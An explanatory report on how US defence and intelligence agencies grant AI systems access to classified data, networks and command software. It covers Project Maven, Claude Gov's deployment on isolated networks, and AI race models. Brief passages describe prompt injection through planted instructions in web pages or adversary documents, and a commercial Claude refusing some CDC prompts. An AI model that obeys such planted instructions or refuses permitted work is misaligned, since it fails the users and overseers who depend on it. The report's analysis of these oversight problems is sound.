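# Why militaries and intelligence agencies give AI systems wider access as the systems improve

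## What access means: data, command systems and networks

Militaries and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search and summarise documents, analyse foreign intelligence, write software and help commanders choose among courses of action. Many of the newer systems rest on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then answer questions or carry out instructions in ordinary language. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, known as frontier models, mostly for civilian customers. Before an armed force can use such a model, someone must decide what it may read, which military software it may feed into and which networks it may reach.

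An AI model's access has three parts (data, command systems and networks), and officials can widen one without changing the others. One model may read secret reports but have no way to send data anywhere. Another may run code on a connected server but read only public web pages. The United States publishes much of its rules on access, so outsiders can describe fairly precisely the steps by which it widens access and who grants them.

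### Data

The lowest step is public information. Next come controlled unclassified information, which carries restrictions on who may see it and pass it on, and then classified information. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines three levels of classification by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written delegation may make the original decision to classify. An official in significant doubt about the level has to choose the lower one.

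Frontier models run on large banks of servers, and the Defense Department rents much of that capacity from commercial cloud companies. It assigns each cloud service an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data it may hold are and how much harm would follow if they were lost, corrupted or leaked. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the department's shared networks, defines four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

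| Information | Impact Level | Usual network |
|---|---|---|
| Public and other non-controlled unclassified | 2 | The cloud provider's internet connection |
| Controlled unclassified | 4, or 5 where the data need extra protection | NIPRNet |
| Confidential and Secret | 6 | SIPRNet |
| Top Secret | Outside the published guide; "7" in semi-official use | JWICS |

The levels differ in network connections and defences as well as in paperwork. At level 2 the department relies on the defences that the cloud company gives all its customers. At levels 4 and 5 traffic passes through a government access point, where the department's staff can monitor it. At level 6 the department can use only clouds reserved for itself or the federal government, and these must either stand alone or connect to Secret networks.

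DISA's guide does not cover systems classified above Secret, which fall under other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "Impact Level 7" a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. An outsider can therefore learn much less from an approval for level 7 than from an approval for level 6.

An Impact Level also sets only an upper limit on how sensitive the data in a service may be. Each part of the department still decides which of its data to put there.

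### Networks and tools

The department keeps its data on separate networks by classification. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret material and the most tightly held intelligence. A 2009 DISA fact sheet, *Network Services (NS)*, lists internet access among NIPRNet's services and describes SIPRNet as the department's largest command-and-control data network. A model on SIPRNet is therefore on the same network as much of the software commanders use to direct forces.

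News reports often describe SIPRNet and JWICS, roughly correctly, as "air-gapped", meaning that they have no link to outside networks. But DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* describes "cross-domain solutions", controlled interfaces that move files, email or web traffic between networks of different classification, by hand or automatically. The separation depends on how well the department secures these interfaces.

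The narrowest form of connection is an isolated copy. The supplier hands over the model, and the customer runs it on a closed machine. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, states that after such a handover Anthropic's model Claude does not change by itself, and that the company can neither alter it nor shut it down. An isolated copy can still give a bad answer, but the answer does no harm until somebody reads it and acts on it.

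The next step is a shared internal network, where the model serves many users and draws on many collections of records. The model is then given tools to run code, edit files, query databases or send messages. With these tools it becomes an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks without waiting for a person at each step. The court noted that the ordinary faults of language models, such as skewed judgments or behavior their developers did not intend, become more dangerous when a model acts with little or no supervision.

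Access to the open internet is the widest step because it lets outsiders reach the agent. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads them may treat them as its user's. If WIRED's October 2026 report is right that a contractor had linked a personal agent to a system on NIPRNet, the risk extends to unapproved AI systems too. The contractor's employer, Accenture, called the allegations meritless, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

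AI systems do not always get tools and internet access in that order. An agent that can rewrite files on SIPRNet but has no internet access could probably do more damage than a chatbot that can search the web but not change anything.

### Command systems

A command system is the software through which commanders see the situation, choose among options and issue orders. An AI model can be involved in an order at four levels. If a brigade has to move supplies overnight, for example, a model at the first level summarises the day's reports, and the staff work out a plan. At the second, it recommends one of three routes. At the third, it prepares the movement order, with units and timings, for the commander to approve. At the fourth, it sends the order, or acts on it, without waiting for approval.

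The commander sees less of the underlying evidence as the system moves from summarizing reports to recommending actions to drafting orders. A summary can leave something out, but an officer who doubts it can open the reports. By the time the system makes a recommendation, it has already discarded some options. When the system drafts the whole order, a tired commander may be tempted just to sign it, and the signature is a weaker safeguard if nobody had time to check the basis for the order. A rule that a human approves every order can therefore mean anything from a careful review to a routine signature.

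Impact Levels grade information and the consequences of losing it, so they do not capture any of this. The same level 6 service may host a model that tidies up minutes and a model that drafts strike orders. When the Pentagon announced its agreements for levels 6 and 7 in May 2026, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) observed that it was unclear how the department would use the tools, beyond a broad reference to warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations. Outsiders could learn how secret the models' data would be, but almost nothing about how closely the models would be involved in decisions.

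### Who grants each step

No single official grants access. The office responsible for a set of records, called the data owner, decides whether a system may read them. The Defense Department's data rules of January 2026 directly affect the owner's power to refuse.

Other officials make the security decision. A cloud service first needs a provisional authorization, which confirms that it meets the requirements of a given Impact Level. The programme manager who wants to build something on that service, whom DISA calls the "mission owner", then needs an authorization to operate, the formal approval required to run a system on a government network. An authorizing official weighs the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and can approve the system outright, approve it with conditions or allow only a test. The approval has an end date. Connecting the system requires further registration.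 DISA may require a system that exchanges data with the internet to appear on a list of permitted NIPRNet traffic, and it reports unauthorized connections so that they can be disconnected.

Individual officials work under common security baselines. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of the committee that sets these baselines for national security systems, which handle classified information.

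This approval process was developed for conventional software, which a supplier can patch. It is harder to apply to a language model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model in the usual sense and has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud companies and the department then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work before approving it for operations. Whenever a better model comes out, officials must either repeat the tests or keep their users on the older one. The faster models improve, the more testing officials must do or the further their users fall behind.

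The commander decides whether staff may treat a system's recommendation as a draft, a default or an instruction. Law and policy limit this choice, but much of the practical difference between the second and third steps of command integration depends on how a headquarters chooses to work.

Suppliers have less control than the public argument about them might suggest. They shape a model's behaviour through training before delivery, and they can write usage limits into their contracts to forbid certain uses. The court called the limits in Anthropic's defence contracts "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. A monitoring tool inside the government version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but the company cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. If the department broke a usage limit, the supplier would probably have to learn of it from someone else.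 The supplier has the most control over the next model, because it can decline to deliver it.

Congress affects access less directly, through legislation. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, first passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might use that supplier's products for sabotage or spying. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify the relevant committees. Legislation also determines what the government may do under an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that allows any use of a model that the law does not forbid.

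### Why better models make access more valuable and more dangerous

Economists call two things complements when having more of one raises the value of the other. Capability and access usually stand in that relation. Write V(c, a) for the value of a model with capability c and access a. The two are complements if

V(strong, wide) − V(strong, narrow) > V(weak, wide) − V(weak, narrow).

The inequality compares what an organisation gives up by refusing wider access to a strong model with what it gives up by refusing it to a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model that reads only maintenance records saves a logistics staff 10 hours a week. Adding supply and deployment records raises the saving to only 12 hours, because the model cannot reliably connect the three. A strong model saves 20 hours with maintenance records alone and 60 with all of them. Moving from the weak model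 to the strong one therefore raises the loss from refusing the extra records from 2 hours a week to 40. A data owner who refused access last year may have the same reasons to refuse this year, but will face much more pressure to grant it.

The potential harm also grows with the model's capability. An intruder who takes over the weak model's account gets three sets of records and has to analyze them, while one who takes over the strong model's account gets the analysis as well. An agent that can navigate a network well enough to fix faults can also cause them.

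Reports from the field fit the first half of this argument but do not prove it. According to MeriTalk, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November 2026 that an agent his team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. A second agent cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builder's own figures, reported without error rates. They also lack a comparison to the same agent under narrower access, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the access and how much from the model.

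The relation also does not always hold. A better model may sometimes need less access, because it can work out from public sources what a weaker one had to read in a secret file. It may also make fewer mistakes per task, so the expected harm could fall even as the worst case gets worse. The inequality explains why the pressure to widen access grows as models improve, but it does not establish whether the gain from a particular widening exceeds the added risk. Whether wider access is prudent depends on which data and tools are involved and who checks the results.

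### A worked example: which units will be unready?

Garrett Lee, who sells security software to government for Broadcom, described a hypothetical case at the same conference. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply information, equipment readiness data and deployment plans, and protects each collection properly. Someone then asks the system which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days.

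For example, maintenance records might show that a third of a battalion's trucks need new transmissions, supply records that the transmissions will arrive in 75 days, and deployment records that the battalion leaves in 40. From these the model would conclude that the battalion will leave without a third of its trucks, which no single record states. The conclusion could be wrong, since a mechanic may know of spares that were never entered in the database. If it is right, it identifies a weakness and the date on which it will matter.

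Lee has a product to sell, and the problem is older than language models. Staff officers have always been able to compare three lists. Obama's 2009 order already lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association that meets the standard for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. But the comparison now takes less labour. An analyst might have taken days to do it for one battalion, while a model can do it for every unit in the army whenever anyone asks.

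The order's procedures assume a slower pace. A person who summarises classified documents must carry their markings over to the new text. But if all three sources are unclassified, there are no markings to carry over, and the answer about the battalion appears on an unclassified screen. A user who suspects that the answer should be secret, but lacks the authority to classify it, must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Agencies can issue classification guides that state in advance which kinds of conclusion are secret. These guides cover only conclusions that somebody foresaw, whereas Lee was worried about "insights we don't even know our data could reveal".

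Each remedy has a drawback. The mission owner could move the whole system up to Impact Level 6, as DISA's rules allow, but mechanics and supply clerks without access to Secret networks could no longer use it. The data owner could withhold the deployment records, which would remove both the risk and the warning. Restricting the question to a few cleared officers would keep most people from seeing the answer, though it relies on someone having guessed which questions are dangerous. A commander needs the warning to find transmissions before the battalion leaves, but an adversary could use the same warning to choose when to attack.

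## 2017–2024: From drone video to language models on classified networks

### More video than analysts could watch

The Defense Department's first large effort to bring modern AI into military operations began because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's footage, according to Allen (2017), and most of the department's sensor data disappeared without anyone looking at it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said at an event covered by AIwire (2017) that analysts sat at their screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time. Much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

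By then image recognition looked good enough to take over some of the counting. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, describes an early demonstration. A colleague of the Marine intelligence officer Colonel Drew Cukor paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary. In April 2017 he signed a memo creating Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to bring together the department's existing algorithm projects in intelligence (Breaking Defense, 2017). Shanahan directed it and Cukor ran it day to day.

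Outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem where data was plentiful, no lives were at stake and occasional failures were acceptable. Drone video seemed to fit. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor said the software should detect 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

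A neural network learns to recognise trucks from many pictures in which people have marked them. Maven needed pictures taken from drones at different heights, angles and resolutions, and only the military had them in quantity. People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. An outside company supplied labelling services on both unclassified and classified networks. Four start-ups then received the same data and competed to build the best algorithm, an arrangement that Shanahan described to OTH (2018), a military journal, as "Darwinism". Maven's first expansion of access was therefore to data, before anyone had a working product.

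Installing the algorithms on military networks was harder. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team had to work with older systems, each with many security safeguards and internal checks, before cloud services made installation easier. By her account, Cukor would not break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy. Shanahan expected an algorithm to be obsolete or less useful after six months, so he preferred to field an imperfect one quickly and improve it in use.

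The first algorithms reached intelligence analysts in December 2017, little more than six months after the project began. Allen, writing that month, reported strong praise from users and called the capability "game-changing". Manson's account is much less flattering. The team chose Somalia for an early deployment partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and the special operators soon disconnected it. They returned to it only after Maven sent someone who understood their work. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, but Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time. Manson interviewed hundreds of people over several years, so her account of how well the early software worked deserves more weight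 than a report from its first weeks.

Maven spread anyway, reaching over 60 sites by the end of 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. By then its algorithms were analysing text, photographs and security-camera feeds as well as drone video. The department was widening access based on what the software might become. That was defensible while a person watched the same footage and a false detection took only a moment of their attention. The same error rate would be far more serious in a list of targets, and Allen had warned that drone footage can also help decide whether an individual is taking part in hostilities and may be attacked.

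### Google leaves and the work continues

Cukor had wanted Google from the start, both to write detection algorithms and to build a kind of Google Earth for war. Google signed in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, and the deal was secret until Gizmodo and The Intercept (2018) reported it the following March. Google's executives described a $9 million contract, but according to The Intercept, the company internally expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

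More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also argued that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, according to excerpts from the letter in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Nearly a dozen employees resigned. Google called its work "non-offensive" and said that most employees who signed had done so before it had a chance to explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With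 Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Days later Google published a set of AI principles that named four areas it would stay out of:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

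The company added that it would go on working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue.

Google promised less in these principles than its employees had asked for. Software that finds trucks in drone video is arguably a surveillance tool, and the text doesn't clearly rule it out if the surveillance follows accepted norms. The employees had ended one contract but had not prevented Google from taking on similar work. In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

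The Pentagon lost Google, a supplier it had badly wanted, but kept the algorithms. They supported operations in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended, and Kraus reports that the Maven team continued to use them afterwards while another company maintained them. This arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work.

Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft received about $30 million for related work from 2019 and Amazon about $20 million from 2020, figures that the researcher Jack Poulson had found in public records. According to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*, the two companies' subcontracts do not name Maven, but others under the same ECS Federal deal do, so the link to the project is an inference. ECS Federal's own role is better documented. Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion* cites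 a Pentagon inspector general who counted four Maven contracts between September 2018 and February 2020, three of them with ECS Federal. ECS Federal had brought Google into the project and stayed after Google left, which probably made Google easier to replace.

Palantir, a data-analysis company that Cukor knew from Afghanistan, took on the user interface that he had once hoped to get from Google. Its prototype became the Maven Smart System, the command software that US forces later used in wartime. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, describes a $91.2 million contract that ran from September 2020 to November 2022. A Pentagon notice of May 2023 then named Palantir as the only suitable supplier for a further $13 million of work, on the grounds that competing systems would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds" of additional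 data connections. A supplier whose software already reads the department's data can use that access as an argument for the next contract, even if a rival's product is better. Poulson cautions against concluding that Palantir and the drone maker Anduril simply took over from Google, because public records do not show how much work Microsoft and Amazon continued to do.

Google's refusal may also have done harm. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and one member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. He may be right that better detection would have shown the crew who was there. But his claim assumes that Google caused the delay and that the software would have been accurate. Maven's early record makes the second assumption hard to accept without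 evidence.

### Chatbots meet the security rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Maven's algorithms could do nothing for the military until people had labelled its footage, but a large language model has already learned from public text and can summarise or draft from the first day, without first being trained on military data. A staff officer only had to open a web page and paste in a document, which sent the document to a private company's servers.

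Suppliers quickly proposed closer connections. In spring 2023, Poulson reports, Palantir presented a platform that joined language models to military software, in a demonstration with simulated drone surveillance and electronic jamming. The department was still working out its position, and in August Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, set up Task Force Lima inside the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to find out where generative AI, which produces text and images, could help and what risks it carried.

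The following month the US Space Force told its staff to stop using web-based generative tools on government computers unless they had specific approval. Lisa Costa, its chief technology and innovation officer, cited data security as the reason, but also predicted in her memo that the technology would transform the service's work. Five weeks later the Pentagon published a strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. According to the Department of the Air Force's summary, its purpose was to "scale advanced capabilities for use across the enterprise".

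The two documents conflict less than they seem to. The Space Force had objected to sending government data over the public internet to companies it had not vetted, not to language models themselves, so a service that kept the data on a government network would address most of its concern. The pause lasted for a while, and suppliers learned from it what they would have to build. Task Force Lima closed in December 2024, and the department replaced it with a unit meant to get AI tools into use quickly.

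Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned all "military and warfare" applications, which on a plain reading covered army payroll work as well as weapons. OpenAI then removed that phrase but still prohibited using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national security work fitted its mission and that it was already helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity. The new policy is harder to apply because someone has to know how a military customer is using the model, rather than just who the customer is.

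In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies, after 18 months of work. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not later appear in another user's answers. The agencies still had to test and accredit the service. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic stated a month later that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft was hosting another company's model and a service can be running before it is approved for real work.

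In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies at Impact Level 6, the grade for Secret data. Palantir already had the data connections that had made it the sole candidate for Maven's software the year before, so Anthropic did not have to build them itself.

### What a supplier gives up on an isolated network

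Anthropic later made Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security users, which the Defense Department has used since March 2025. In its 2026 ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how deployment works, using facts that neither side disputed.

Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the department or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then test the model by comparing its answers with baseline results and with people's work. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. Once officials approve the model, it runs on the government's side, and the prompts and answers stay there.

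Anthropic protects its commercial service against misuse by training Claude to follow human intentions, running safeguards that watch for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Only the training carries over fully to the closed network. The safeguards there can't alert Anthropic or intervene, and the usage policy is only a contractual obligation.

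A company that can't see how its model is used may miss errors as well as misuse. If it runs a public service, it can notice that the model keeps getting one kind of question wrong, but on a classified network it learns only what the customer decides to pass on. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" on Claude's performance from government customers, and the government did not dispute this. That feedback is weak evidence of how often Claude made mistakes. If the model left a crucial sentence out of a summary of a secret report, Anthropic would find out only if an analyst caught the omission and was allowed to describe it.

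A customer has good reasons to want a model that runs without the supplier's involvement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners and fixed the problem. A health agency can usually wait for such a repair, but an intelligence unit may not be able to during an operation. If the model is isolated, nobody outside the department can change it or switch it off, and the department keeps running the version it tested.

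That stability also means that models are replaced slowly. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain phrase, hidden in a document, makes a model ignore its instructions. The supplier can start filtering for the phrase on its public service almost at once, but the copy on a classified network stays vulnerable until the customer adds its own filter or the supplier trains a new model and the department tests it. In the meantime, any captured or intercepted adversary document that the system processes could contain the phrase.

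Anthropic also allowed more on these networks than it did for the public. By January 2026 its terms for defence users permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These networks were also where the company could see least, so the department itself had to check how the models were used, under rules that the government had written for its own agencies. The ruling's account of the facts describes no breach of Anthropic's terms.

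### The 2024 memorandum and its fate

The most detailed of those rules came from President Joe Biden. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, he told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and his administration published an accompanying framework that listed prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not rely on it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They also had to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

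These prohibitions bound the agencies that ran the networks and could see the prompts, so isolation did not weaken them as it did a supplier's contract. Several only restated existing law, while the rule on nuclear weapons and the testing conditions for casualty estimates were policy. But the prohibitions rested on presidential authority, so a later president could withdraw them without asking Congress or any supplier.

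Biden had issued the memorandum to carry out part of his 2023 executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, which included the memorandum, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. The Department of the Air Force lists the framework on a public page of AI guidance, but credits it to the Treasury and doesn't say whether it still applies. After January 2025 suppliers could not safely treat the prohibitions as settled policy, and any supplier that had counted on them to rule out a particular use could rely only on the law and its own contract.

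## Competition with China and the argument that speed matters more than caution

When Trump made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy in January 2025, officials saw China as the main rival. They argue that if China's forces adopt AI first, the United States may lose more through its own caution than through faults in its systems. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put this simply as speed wins, but the idea is older. In 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a Democratic debate that the country was potentially losing an AI arms race to China (Foreign Policy, 2019). By then, theorists had worked out how such a race could make everyone less safe even if each competitor behaved sensibly.

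### A race in which caution costs the lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.
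4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The race settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

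Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The follower can beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it races. If the leader instead cuts its safety to 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win, for a payoff of less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by racing. The leader therefore settles at 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster.

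When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, for example, a team with a lead of 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70% risk of disaster. The stronger team wins at any level of enmity, but its victory is more dangerous when enmity is higher.

The same formula partly supports those who want to stay well ahead. With a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and enmity still at 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety. But the lead has to come from capability, because a team that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up the safety that a lead was supposed to make possible.

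Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might draw, with µ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The first row is the easiest to derive. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. If the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n among n equal teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). For two teams at full enmity, s is 0.5.

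Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. In the first row, at full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger, but their formulas show an exception. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know each other's strength run less risk than two that know only their own, because a leader that knows it is far ahead has room to be careful.

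### Later models of safety and performance

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to introduce a powerful new weapon or system that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state has to trade the safety of the technology against its performance. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance does more to raise a state's chance of victory.

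Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind or far ahead may compete less, but one that learns the two sides are close may cut safety drastically in order to win. On balance, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own, unless the race is highly decisive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related finding by Fudenberg and Koh that two firms under a common risk of disaster find it harder to hold to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Secrecy is therefore a much less reliable safeguard than the 2013 paper implied.

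The hostility between rivals matters as well as the gap between them. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. A very hostile state close behind the leader may use the technology before learning how to make it safe.

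Better safety techniques don't necessarily solve the problem. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of another model by Trager and colleagues, describes a breakthrough that makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy may be as risky as before, because competitors may put the effort they save on safety into performance. Something similar could happen with access. If a new test halves the chance that an agent damages a file, officials may connect the agent to twice as many files.

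All of this assumes that the players weigh risks against gains. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe steps. Unsafe steps sped up their progress but added to their own risk. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race stood, rather than on the level of risk or their general appetite for it. A game differs greatly from decision-making in a defence ministry, but the result suggests that officials who believe they are behind may cut back on safety even when the danger ought to deter them.

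### How well military adoption fits

The prize in the 2013 model is a single invention that settles everything. Trump has described AI in much the same way. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

Most decisions about access are much smaller. A logistics staff that connects a model to its deployment records saves some hours a week and can disconnect the model if it performs badly, as special operators did with Maven's early software. The outcome of a war doesn't depend on those hours, so the race is hardly decisive in Trager's sense and gives little reason to skip checks. The stakes are higher in cyber operations, where an agent that finds a weakness first may be able to use it before the defender reacts. Hundreds of small decisions could also add up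 to a large advantage, although an army that makes them one at a time can learn from its mistakes.

The race models also assume that a disaster harms everyone, but many military failures mainly harm the side that made them. A commander who sends a battalion abroad because of a wrong readiness forecast harms his own troops, so his army has a strong reason to test the forecast. The models fit much better when a failure harms people who had no say in how carefully anyone tested the system, as when an AI agent breaks into the wrong country's hospital or a false warning leads one side to fire.

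States have worse information than the models assume. American officials cannot inspect Chinese military systems, and according to a paper carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), the Pentagon cannot yet predict the effects of its own AI in war. This resembles the safest row of the table, except that the teams in that row know the odds. Officials have to guess, and they may prefer to guess high. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so increase the risk.

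The models match the record closely on one point, the trade of reliability for speed. Shanahan gave up some reliability to field Maven's algorithms early, and officials face the same choice each time they test a new frontier model for a classified network. In the 2013 model, shortening those tests lowers s. Whether that is reckless depends on what the system is then allowed to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. That is a forecast about a future race, and Maven's flickering markings on drone video are not evidence for it.

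### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that no AI arms race exists. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and called the contest with China an "adoption competition", which will favour the organisation that is better at using the technology.

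His argument about budget share is weaker than his argument about adoption. Connecting a model to another database costs almost nothing compared with a warship, so two armed forces could compete intensely to give AI wider access without their budgets showing much of it. An arms race suggests that the side with more weapons is ahead, but adoption matters too, because an army could buy the best model available and gain very little if its records are disorganized or its officers ignore the answers.

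Scharre still worries that people will lose control of some military systems, that wars will speed up, and that countries will cut corners on testing if they believe they are in a race. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) had already called the belief that they are in a race a greater danger to each country than falling behind. If that is right, officials who talk of an arms race help produce the behaviour they fear, though dropping the phrase would not end the competition.

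In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, accepted the reasons the US military pursues technological superiority but argued that superiority is not the same as security. He drew on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, and expected complex, opaque and novel technologies that interact with one another to produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage. A country could lead in military AI and still be in more danger than before, partly from its own systems and partly from its rivals' weaker ones.

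A good reply to both men is that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unreliable systems. In a forum discussion, *AI arms race*, a reader of the 2013 race paper argued that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* describes the Sparrow, an American air-to-air missile that had technical problems in Vietnam and that air crews struggled to use effectively. In that war, technology that was superior on paper did not deliver what its owners expected. If safety is part of performance, a state that neglects it falls behind, and much of the trade-off in the race models disappears.

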